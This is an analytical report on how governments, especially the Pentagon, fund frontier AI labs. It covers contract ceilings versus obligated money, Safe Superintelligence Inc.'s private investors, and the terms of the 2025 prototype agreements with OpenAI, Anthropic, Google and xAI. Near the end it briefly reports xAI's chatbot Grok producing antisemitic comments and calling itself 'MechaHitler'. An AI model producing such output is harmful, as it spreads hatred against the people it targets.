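# Defence and government funding of frontier AI labs, and whether labs founded on safety attract it

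## How governments fund AI companies, and the claim about safety

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best-known American examples, and the US Department of Defense signed agreements with all four in 2025. The department, better known as the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

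Some labs aim further, at superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In an interview transcribed in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that artificial general intelligence would be something like a co-worker and that superintelligence means something far more capable. In June 2024 he and two partners started Safe Superintelligence Inc., which planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. It would have no revenue until then, and one guess at the time was that a state would fund it.

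Armed forces have ordinary reasons to want today's models. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon's public list of uses, which includes command and control, operational planning, weapons testing, intelligence and cyber operations, as well as administrative work such as human resources, procurement and legal compliance. In March 2026, Takshashila judged that generative AI mostly helps soldiers and officials with text, code, analysis and simulation, and does not decide whom to kill. The Pentagon's task force on the technology had warned of invented facts, unexplainable answers, security holes and poor testing methods.

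The case for wanting superintelligence depends on power that does not exist yet. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses a national programme to build it, predicts that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and calls for controls like those in the nuclear chain of command. It also complains that planners are leaving out the military implications, an omission that makes the spending hard to justify. A defence ministry that accepted the prediction would want to have the technology and keep it from rivals.

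### Routes for public money

American law distinguishes financial assistance from contracts. USAspending's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) defines financial assistance, which includes grants, as a transfer of money to an outside body for a public purpose set by Congress, and a contract as a purchase of goods or services that an agency needs for its own work. A research grant therefore gives the government a say over how the recipient spends that money and what it reports back, but little say over the rest of the company.

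An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, with control that depends on the size of the holding and any voting or board rights attached. The nearest precedent is a small investment by In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies, which put about $2 million into the data-analysis company Palantir in an early funding round, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Palantir has since received at least $1.4 billion from the Defense Department. The investment seems to have done more to introduce Palantir to a government customer than to give the government control over the company.

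When a government buys a finished service, it is a very large customer that can bargain over terms or leave. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced access to ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). A 2026 agreement, also announced by GSA, offers discounted prices based on use. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access. The 2025 deal gave OpenAI hardly any funding, but it brought users and familiarity, and the government gained a cheap tool that its staff may come to depend on.

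Under a prototype agreement, the government pays a company to build or adapt something for trial. Legally, the agreement is an "other transaction", a contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the negotiators as starting from a blank sheet of paper, able to settle ownership of inventions, rights over data and the specification case by case. The state can therefore shape the product more closely than a buyer of finished software can. If the prototype succeeds, and the Pentagon chose its maker by competition, it can award production work to the same company without a new competition. The drawback is weaker oversight of costs. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted to see what they were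 paying for.

Finally, a state can lend a company computers, land, power or buildings that it owns. The clearest American model is from the Second World War. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) recounts that most US munitions production in that war came from plants that the government owned and private firms ran. This route could give the state more control than any other, because the company cannot continue the work if the state takes the site back. It also need not involve paying the company.

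### Ceilings and committed money

Announcements of defence contracts tend to lead with the ceiling, which is the most a contract can pay. Obligations and outlays are better measures of funding. In USAspending's terms, an obligation is a government promise to spend, and an outlay is money that has left the treasury.

OpenAI's prototype agreement of June 2025 is easy to misread. OpenAI announced a contract "with a $200 million ceiling". The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the official notice of that day's awards, gives the same value but lists only $1,999,998, or 1 per cent, as obligated. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that other big Pentagon technology contracts can spread their headline sums over as much as a decade, whereas this work was due to finish in July 2026. A reader could therefore reasonably have expected the other 99 per cent to follow soon.

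The procurement record for the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, republished by the data company HigherGov and last modified on 31 March 2026, still listed $2.0 million as obligated, with the end date moved to June 2027. HigherGov also lists a separate OpenAI agreement with US Cyber Command worth $3.5 million, all of it obligated. Public reporting on other transactions is patchy, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, so absence from a database is weak evidence that no money moved.

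Gaps like this are common and have nothing to do with AI. The table compares OpenAI's two agreements with two awards from the same official notice and a headset programme that GAO reviewed.

| Award | Ceiling or stated value | Obligated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier AI prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million (March 2026) | 1% |
| OpenAI, Cyber Command training | $3.5 million | $3.5 million (October 2025) | 100% |
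| Borsight, avionics for training aircraft | $2.18 billion | $8.8 million (at award) | 0.4% |
| American Electronic Warfare Associates, aircraft testing | $467 million | nothing (at award) | 0% |
| Microsoft, augmented-reality headset for the Army | $21.9 billion, later reduced | about $1.4 billion (April 2025) | 6% |

A contract's ceiling is the most the customer may spend under it, and the customer can stop before reaching that amount. Microsoft's ten-year headset agreement with the Army had a ceiling larger than many countries' defence budgets, but the Army cut the programme back after the device ran into hardware and software trouble.

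The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine AI firms in one fiscal year. The nine include large investors in the labs as well as direct recipients. The Pentagon's budget is nearly $1 trillion.

### From the 1993 dinner to commercial technology

Prototype agreements became a favoured way of buying AI because the Pentagon had spent decades trying to reach companies that did not want its business. The usual account begins in autumn 1993, when Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the main defence contractors to dinner. The Cold War was over, and the defence budget fell by more than 15 per cent between 1991 and 1996, according to WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023). Perry told the guests to expect firms to disappear. In an interview that November, reprinted in Aviation Week's *From The Archives*,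 he predicted that most parts of the market would shrink to a third of their mid-1980s size, and advised the industry to rely on commercial suppliers for electronics, semiconductors and software. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Northrop with Grumman. More than 75 firms became five, which still receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money.

Mullins argues, more convincingly, that the dinner mattered less than this story suggests. One study estimated that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. A Pentagon official gave executives much the same warning in 1992. Later research found that defence mergers tracked mergers across the economy more closely than they tracked defence spending. The Pentagon did not abandon commercial technology after the dinner either. A 1994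 law required it to buy commercial goods wherever practicable, and Mullins attributes the poor results partly to cuts in the acquisition workforce, which shrank by half between 1989 and 1999.

The Pentagon turned to Silicon Valley later, in 2015, when Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened an office there to sign technology deals in months instead of years. The office's staff noticed that a new law allowed a successful prototype agreement to lead straight to production. GAO found that spending through other transactions rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the default for software programmes. But the traditional contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each received more through them between 2021 and 2024 than Microsoft did.

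### Two meanings of "safe"

GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes an explanation of the first word in the name of Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence Inc.: "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Internet companies call their content moderation teams "trust and safety". A model that is safe in the trust and safety sense refuses to write abuse or instructions for crime, and its makers can often achieve this by adding filters to a finished system.

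The standard definition of nuclear safety, in Electropedia's *nuclear safety* (2014), is maintaining proper operating conditions at a plant, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from radiation. In a June 2024 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture for Safe Superintelligence*, Sutskever said a safe AI system "will not harm humanity at a large scale". AIwire (2024) reported that his company hoped to build this safety into the system itself instead of adding guardrails afterwards.

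The comparison sets a demanding standard, perhaps more so than Sutskever intended. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, close to the risks of everyday life. Engineers now grade safety equipment similarly. At the strictest level, it may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Such figures only make sense for a particular system in a particular setting, and elected bodies and regulators, not the builders, are supposed to decide what risk is tolerable. The phrase "will not harm humanity" specifies neither a number nor a setting, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI labs use engineers' vocabulary without the method behind it.

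A usage restriction is a term that forbids certain uses of a lab's model. It fits neither meaning well. A perfectly dependable model can still come with a contract that rules out surveillance. Much of the argument about safety and defence money depends on which of these a lab is offering.

### Three claims

The first claim is that labs aiming at superintelligence will receive large defence funding. The main reason to believe it is cost. In June 2024, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, and cited common estimates of $100 billion or more for a computing cluster able to produce human-level AI. Even a fully paid $200 million agreement would cover only a small part of the cost of such a cluster. The article raised the possibility that Sutskever was hoping for government investment but discounted it, because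 a founder so worried about safety seemed unlikely to cede control to a powerful and unpredictable institution.

Another claim is that government contracts change what labs build and permit. Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models tailored for classified work, in June 2025, and OpenAI has ChatGPT Gov, as R&D World reported. These products are weak evidence for the claim, since any large buyer might get a special edition, and a change to the rules for all users would be stronger evidence. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, and signed its $200 million agreement the following year. If contracts caused that change, OpenAI was responding to the prospect of them.

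People give two arguments for the remaining claim, that a safety mission raises defence interest. The first is that armies handle dangerous machinery and have long had formal rules on acceptable risk, so a lab that specialises in making models do what their operators intend should appeal to them. The second comes from Khlaaf and Myers West, who suggest that because labs use the same words as military safety engineers, officials may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety". On their account, a safety mission attracts defence buyers through the lab's reputation, even though its systems may not be dependable.

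The other argument is that when a lab warns that AI is very dangerous, it also implies that AI is very powerful. Anthropic and other labs compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for controls on its spread. The Takshashila Institution argues that if the comparison holds, an elected government has a better claim than a company to control the technology. This explains why a state would take an interest in AI, but it does not show that the state would fund the labs, since a government that wants control can also legislate or compel companies to comply.

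A lab's focus on safety could also deter government funding. People who think their product is dangerous tend to limit what customers may do with it, and a military customer has to worry that a supplier's rule or a model's refusal will interfere with an operation. Some officials also dislike talk of safety. US Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Khlaaf and Myers West, has dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as no way to win in AI. In early 2026 Anthropic would not give up two restrictions on military use, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", or layered protections around the model, Fortune (2026) reported. So the Pentagon may have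 objected to a supplier's veto over uses while still welcoming safety engineering. A ministry that buys from a safety-minded lab may only be buying a strong model, so isolating the effect of safety requires comparing labs whose models are about equally good.

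## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: expected state money and actual investors

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. About six months earlier, he had joined other board members in removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then changed his mind. On 19 June 2024 he announced Safe Superintelligence Inc., or SSI. His two partners were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024, *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*).

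The founders published a short statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *AI #69*. They described an American company with one goal, one product, and offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. They wrote that they chose those cities because they had deep roots there and could recruit good engineers. Sutskever is Israeli and studied at the country's Open University, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The founders said the company would improve its AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever said having nothing to sell in the meantime would spare it the pressure of running a large product in "a competitive rat race".

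The founders also wrote that their business model protected the work from short-term commercial pressure, but did not say what that model was. Hetzner pointed out that they had not explained how they would cover their costs or earn investors a return, or whether they would cap investors' profits as OpenAI had. The Information wrote a mock advertisement for investors who could accept "the total absence of any business plan". Gross said that raising capital would not be among the company's problems.

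### Why a state seemed a possible backer

The argument for expecting state money has four premises:

1. Superintelligence may cost $100 billion or more to build.
2. A lab without products has no revenue, so outsiders must pay the whole bill.
3. Private investors will not put up such a sum for a company with nothing to sell.
4. A state would.

In June 2024 Transformer argued that nobody could raise $100 billion without a product roadmap, even in that year's investment climate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected models to cost $1 billion to train that year and $10 billion the next, and Microsoft was reportedly considering a $100 billion computing cluster. Transformer thought the cost of human-level AI might approach $1 trillion. None of these figures included salaries, which are very high because few people can do the work.

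Transformer then considered three possibilities. Sutskever might believe that better algorithms would bring the cost of human-level AI down to around $10 billion, and that superintelligence would not cost much more. He might be hoping for government investment, and Transformer noted that the company would have offices in both the US and Israel. Or he might have persuaded a technology giant "like Apple or Nvidia" to pay. Transformer thought the first most likely because it doubted that Sutskever would cede control, an objection that applies about equally to taking money from a government or a technology giant.

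Other commentators in 2024 wrote mainly about private money. The blogger thezvi disliked the whole venture but found it highly plausible that this team could do without a product, which amounts to rejecting the third premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former colleague of Sutskever's, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the US government would end up in charge of building superintelligence, but he was writing about the leading labs in general. Transformer mentioned that Gross had invested in Aschenbrenner's new firm, but this shows little more than that the two men knew each other.

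After SSI's first funding round, an anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the company perhaps the closest thing to a modern Manhattan Project. The commenter was impressed by its single goal and its refusal to release anything along the way, but did not predict that the government would fund it. Another anonymous commenter replied that SSI lacked the Manhattan Project's urgency, clear goals and public ownership.

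### Who paid

Private investors funded Safe Superintelligence. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, from investors including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Five months later, Nolan relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was raising over $1 billion more at a valuation above $30 billion. Greenoaks, a San Francisco investment firm, was leading the round with $500 million.

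The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* then reported new funding of $2 billion and, citing the Financial Times, a valuation of $32 billion. These seem to be earlier and later reports of the same round. A blog post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), put the total raised by that November at $3 billion, which matches two rounds, of $1 billion and $2 billion, and no third. The valuation had risen more than sixfold in about seven months, during which the company released nothing.

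In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and Sutskever turned it down. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta's superintelligence lab. Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president. This chronology comes from FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecaster's attempt to work out what the company is doing.

The largest investment came on 27 July 2026, when Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips that AI labs use, bought a stake in SSI and gave it access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin. The two companies will also work together on the design of current and future hardware. SSI said the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Until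 then SSI had relied on Google's cloud service, according to *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (eWeek, 2026).

Neither Nvidia nor Safe Superintelligence disclosed the size of the investment. The $5 billion figure comes from the press. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) gives the clearest account of its origin, attributing it to one person briefed on the deal. Other coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) and the Israeli newspaper Calcalist's *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup*, gave different figures or none for this deal and for the total.

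| Source | Nvidia's investment | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "substantial", no amount | not given |
| Seetharaman | $5 billion, from one unnamed person | not given |
| eWeek | $5 billion (citing Bloomberg); several billion (citing TechCrunch) | not given |
| SiliconANGLE | several billion (citing Bloomberg) | over $7 billion (citing PitchBook) |
| Globes | about $5 billion | $7 billion |
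| Calcalist | no amount | over $3 billion before the deal |
| FutureSearch | $5 billion | about $8 billion |

SiliconANGLE and eWeek, writing on the same day, took different figures from Bloomberg, perhaps because Bloomberg updated its story. The $8 billion total is the sum of the three rounds and probably the best estimate, but more than 60 per cent of it depends on anonymous sources. The source of the $7 billion figure is less clear. FutureSearch also warns that online company profiles contradict one another, and it calls one total of $14.1 billion fabricated. One automatically generated page even lists $1.2 million of revenue for SSI.

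No state appears among SSI's named investors. Nvidia's announcement lists Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, Greenoaks and Sequoia. SiliconANGLE adds Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, while Globes adds Atreides and two Israeli investors, OurCrowd and VentureIsrael. Some public money may still have reached SSI indirectly, because venture capital firms invest other people's money. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News described the typical backers of the biggest funds as pension funds and endowments. A public pension fund could therefore hold a small stake in SSI without anyone announcing it, but such a stake would give a defence ministry no say in what the company builds.

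### How the premises have held up

Nobody yet knows how much superintelligence will cost. SSI has raised about $8 billion, which is 8 per cent of $100 billion but not far below the $10 billion that Transformer thought might pay for human-level AI if the algorithms improved enough. Sutskever's public remarks fit that cheaper plan. In the November 2025 interview he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, meaning progress from ever larger models and computers, and that another age of research would begin in 2026. By July 2026 he was saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and needed a big computer. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can look for a better method first and scale it up afterwards, but they suggest that SSI's costs are about to grow. If the method works, the next computer may cost far more than this one.

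The premise about revenue has held. Dina reported that at the time of the Nvidia deal the company had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon. Gavin Baker, who founded the SSI investor Atreides, said in July that SSI would launch a model in August 2026. None had appeared by 25 November, and FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement before the end of the year at 3 per cent. It also gave a 40 per cent chance that the company would show the public nothing through 2028. Sutskever has softened the original pledge a little. FutureSearch notes that in November 2025 he accepted that even a direct path to superintelligence would probably involve a gradual release.

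But a company without revenue can still make money for its investors if they sell their shares at a higher valuation or a larger company buys the whole business. Several anonymous commenters on Hacker News explained the September 2024 round this way, and one correctly predicted that Sutskever would soon raise more at a higher price. Meta's approach showed that there was also a willing buyer. Another commenter calculated that if a superintelligence that cured every disease were worth $2 trillion, a valuation of $5 billion would imply a 1 in 400 chance of success. This estimate is very crude, since it ignores dilution from later rounds and assumes that the company could collect the full value of its cures, but it does explain why someone might sensibly invest in a project that will probably fail.

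So the claim that private investors would not pay was too pessimistic for sums of a few billion dollars, though nobody has tested it at $100 billion. Nvidia is also an unusual investor, because SSI needs the processors it sells. Globes expected purchases of those processors to repay the investment, and eWeek mentioned critics who see Nvidia's stakes in its own customers as circular. Nvidia may get part of its money back as soon as SSI orders hardware, whereas an ordinary fund gets nothing back until it sells its shares. This gives chipmakers a reason to finance labs that other investors would find too expensive, at least while the chipmakers' own profits last. Two years earlier, Transformer had named Nvidia as a possible backer but thought a cheap route to superintelligence more likely, and what happened looks like a mixture of the two.

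Known defence contracts with AI labs are small compared with these sums. An investment of $5 billion is 25 times the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with labs, and close to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' total of $5.8 billion for nine AI firms.

The last premise, that a state would pay, has the least support. The Pentagon could in theory find $100 billion, but that is about a tenth of its annual budget and more than Israel's entire yearly defence spending. SSI sells nothing, so a government couldn't buy a finished service from it. A government could instead offer a research grant, take an equity stake or sign a prototype agreement, but committing tens of billions of dollars in any of these ways would require unusual trust in about 50 people who publish nothing.

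Forecasts of state involvement support this premise only modestly. For *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, the think tank IAPS asked workshop participants who would build the first AI system past a very advanced threshold, called AIR-10, assuming that this happened in the US by 2035. On average, they gave a project led by the US government a 34 per cent chance, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 61 per cent. They gave 9 per cent to the arrangement most like the one people imagined for SSI, in which the government hires a single private contractor. That contractor could be any American lab, and the government already uses models from several of them.

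Transformer's point about control has held up fairly well. Sutskever refused to sell to Meta, which would have ended SSI's independence. But he is apparently willing to give up some secrecy for computing power, since Nvidia said it invested after "obtaining rare access" to research that SSI guards closely. The terms are private, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia also received a board seat or any veto. A government that supplied most of $100 billion would surely want more than a look at the research, and it would have legal powers over SSI that Nvidia lacks.

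SSI is a poor test of whether a safety mission attracts defence money, because it has nothing that a soldier or an analyst could use, and any ministry might ignore such a lab, whatever its name. It has the most explicit safety name of any frontier lab, so its lack of visible defence funding counts slightly against the idea. SSI also hasn't published a method that a buyer could judge. In June 2024 thezvi complained that Sutskever had given no meaningful account of how he would make a superintelligence safe, and the company has released no research since. An official attracted by the word "safe" would have to rely on Sutskever's reputation, or ask for the kind of private access that Nvidia got.

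### What secrecy can hide

There is no public evidence that SSI has a defence or intelligence contract with the United States or Israel. How much this tells us depends on how large such a contract would be.

SSI could easily have a small government contract that is not publicly known. OpenAI's agreement with US Cyber Command is worth only $3.5 million, and a similar research contract with SSI might attract no attention. Public records of prototype agreements are incomplete, and a classified contract might not appear in them at all. SSI's silence is weak evidence that it has no such contract. FutureSearch found that the company's updates page carried only news of funding, leadership and computing in November 2026. SSI publishes no research, so it is unlikely to announce a secret customer.

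Tens of billions of dollars would be much harder to conceal, though governments have managed it before. Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project, as an anonymous commenter on Hacker News pointed out. But that project built enormous plants and employed a great many people, while SSI has about 50 staff. If Nvidia's investment of around $5 billion, together with access to new chips, is enough to multiply SSI's computing power by ten, the company had rather little computing power before July 2026. A lab with a rich secret sponsor would presumably have had more, and less reason to sell part of itself to a chipmaker. This reasoning fails if a government lets SSI use state-owned computers that neither side reports publicly, but nothing suggests such an arrangement.

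SSI's secrecy, which some people treat as a sign of state involvement, has simpler explanations. Its ideas are almost the only valuable thing it owns, and competitors with far more computing power could copy them quickly. It may also fear spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and even someone who thinks this is exaggerated might tighten security. Guards, screened visitors or a ban on phones at an SSI office would be weak evidence of a government customer, because a worried private lab would take the same precautions.

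The Tel Aviv office is similarly weak evidence for Israeli state money, because the founders have roots in the city and recruit there. Better evidence of state work would be job advertisements that require a security clearance, an office officially approved to handle classified material, or a line in a government budget. An investor's filing that disclosed a state shareholder would be better still.

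## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four labs

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four labs that had finished models: OpenAI in June, then Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Safe Superintelligence, which has had no product to sell to a military, was not among them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading data analysis and AI through the department, signed for the Pentagon. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million.

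CDAO (2025) announced that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model takes actions as well as writing text, for a variety of missions. For example, an agent could draft a request for spare parts, check the stock and place the order. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reports that the armed forces had already tried agents on staff work. They severely restricted, but did not forbid, projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation.

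OpenAI and the Department of Defense described the work differently. OpenAI listed examples such as health care for service members, data on programmes and purchases, and cyber defence, and required every use to fit its usage policies. The Department's notice of the same award mentions "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means roughly the office work of any large organisation. Both descriptions can be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not have learned that the agreement covered warfighting.

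### What the Pentagon committed at signing

The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists each of the July awards at a value of $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated at signing. OpenAI's June award had the same figures. Across the four agreements, the Pentagon announced up to $800 million and committed just under $8 million at signing, or 1 per cent.

The third recipient listed in the July notice is AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. xAI's name does not appear in the notice, but AIQ Phase is almost certainly the firm through which xAI took its award, because CDAO named xAI as a recipient on the same day and the four agreement numbers are consecutive.

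Sources disagree about how long the agreements last. The Pentagon's notices estimated completion in July 2026, about a year after signing, whereas Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. Procurement records support two years, as HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, for Anthropic's agreement, and *HQ08832590015*, for AIQ Phase, both give an end date in July 2027. The ceiling for each lab works out at $100 million a year over two years, or $200 million if the Pentagon had spent it all in one.

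Most of that money depends on options the Pentagon did not have to exercise. Breaking Defense pointed out that the total would reach $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option in all four agreements. The OpenAI record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, suggests that CDAO was slow to do so. By the end of March 2026, the potential value listed there had risen by only $1, presumably as a correction. The record leaves out the other $198 million, perhaps because CDAO had not yet exercised the options. The records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they can't show whether either company received more later.

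A low initial commitment is normal for federal AI contracts, though 1 per cent is low even by that standard. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, or about 8 per cent. The Pentagon accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value.

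The four labs' combined ceiling of $800 million is less than 1 per cent of that Pentagon total. The comparison is rough because a search for the word "AI" returns some contracts that are mostly about other things and misses some that do involve AI. But it suggests that a defence budget for AI can be large without much of it going directly to frontier labs. Denford and colleagues found that large, established vendors dominate the market. Those vendors may pass some money to labs by buying access to their models, and public totals for the labs' own agreements would not include it.

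### Terms common to all four

The announcements revealed little about what each side had promised. In September 2026 the news site The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers, including the original agreements and later amendments, which it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces.

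The agreements go beyond an ordinary software purchase by setting up a continuing exchange of information. Under a provision common to all four, the labs provide access to their best language models, brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology seems to be heading, and comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI. The Pentagon, in turn, may give the labs test data for military uses, its plans for future AI adoption, and briefings on operational missions and threats.

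The Pentagon wrote that those briefings were meant to "inform development / release of technologies". This bears on the claim that government contracts change what labs build, because it shows that officials hoped to affect the labs' development work, and possibly their release decisions, as well as buy the results. The influence is mild, since a lab can listen to a briefing and then do nothing. Still, a company that regularly hears about military problems from a customer will probably work on more of them.

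The labs also gain some influence over the Pentagon. Under its agreement, Google will help "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", and the other three labs also promise feedback on strategy. Defence contractors have long lobbied for their own products, but here the Pentagon has ordered the advice as part of the work. Labs that advise the Pentagon on how to adopt frontier AI have an obvious reason to recommend adopting more of it.

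Engineers and policy experts from all four labs also take part in tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants work through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. Officials can learn what a model might contribute without relying on it in a real operation, and the labs' staff can learn what commanders need.

Some of the more striking duties come from Google's agreement, and it is unclear whether the other labs accepted them too. Google was to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings, and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, noted that the isolated version of Google's cloud was already approved for secret and top-secret work.

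In all four agreements, the parties also anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for real problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Iterative refinement normally means a cycle in which users try a model, report where it fails, and get an adjusted version to try again. The adjustment could be as small as a change to the model's instructions, or it could involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Anthropic said it would build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data".

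Fine-tuning a copy for one customer does not change the public version, so this clause shows that the Pentagon wanted a special product, not that it changed the labs' general models. The lab also usually keeps control of the copy. An Anthropic official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* said the company does not share its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Without the weights, the Pentagon cannot retrain the model or run it independently of Anthropic and its cloud partners.

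Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The disclosed terms do show close collaboration, but its purpose is less clear. "Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, unarmed vehicles or software that runs without supervision. Intelligence analysis can also serve different purposes, including choosing a target and avoiding a war.

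The redacted passages might settle the question. As the project grew, the Pentagon added deliverables (things the contractor must hand over), but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 amendment that let OpenAI's models run on classified networks. The redactions probably also skew the public picture. Details of seminars and strategy advice are easier to release than a description of a working military prototype, so the agreements may look more like consultancy than they are.

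It is also not certain which papers are final. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that a clause about model refusals, in the papers for a later OpenAI amendment, came from a draft released by mistake. They said this only about that clause, not about the terms that appear in all four agreements.

### The risk-forecasting clause

Another shared term bears directly on whether safety work attracts defence money. The labs must provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what might go wrong with future AI and think up ways someone might misuse it. The Pentagon justified this by saying that frontier labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear vision of what is coming next. It wanted their help "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks".

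This is good evidence that the Pentagon pays for safety expertise. Before releasing a model, a careful lab tries to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and uses the answer to decide on protections. A military officer can use the same answer to estimate what an enemy with a similar model could do. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to want a safety team's findings even if it does not care about the team's wider aims. Avoiding strategic surprise, one of the clause's two purposes, is a traditional military concern. The other, mitigating risks, is closer to what the labs mean by safety.

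Anthropic presented safety as a reason to buy. In its announcement, it offered "our advanced risk forecasting capabilities" to help anticipate hostile uses of AI. The wording is so close to that of the contracts that one was probably taken from the other, or both from an earlier document. Anthropic also argued that its safety testing and strict usage policies made its model, Claude, "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. It later had a dispute with the Pentagon over those policies, when it refused to sign an amendment that lacked two restrictions on use.

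But the Pentagon put the same risk-forecasting clause in xAI's agreement. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that xAI also received the same ceiling and initial payment, shortly after its chatbot, Grok, had produced a series of antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". If officials had been paying extra for a reputation for safety, Anthropic would probably have received better terms than xAI. Instead, they credited all "frontier AI labs" with skill at forecasting risk, and CDAO's announcement praised the companies as a group for pioneering work on the technology's benefits and risks.

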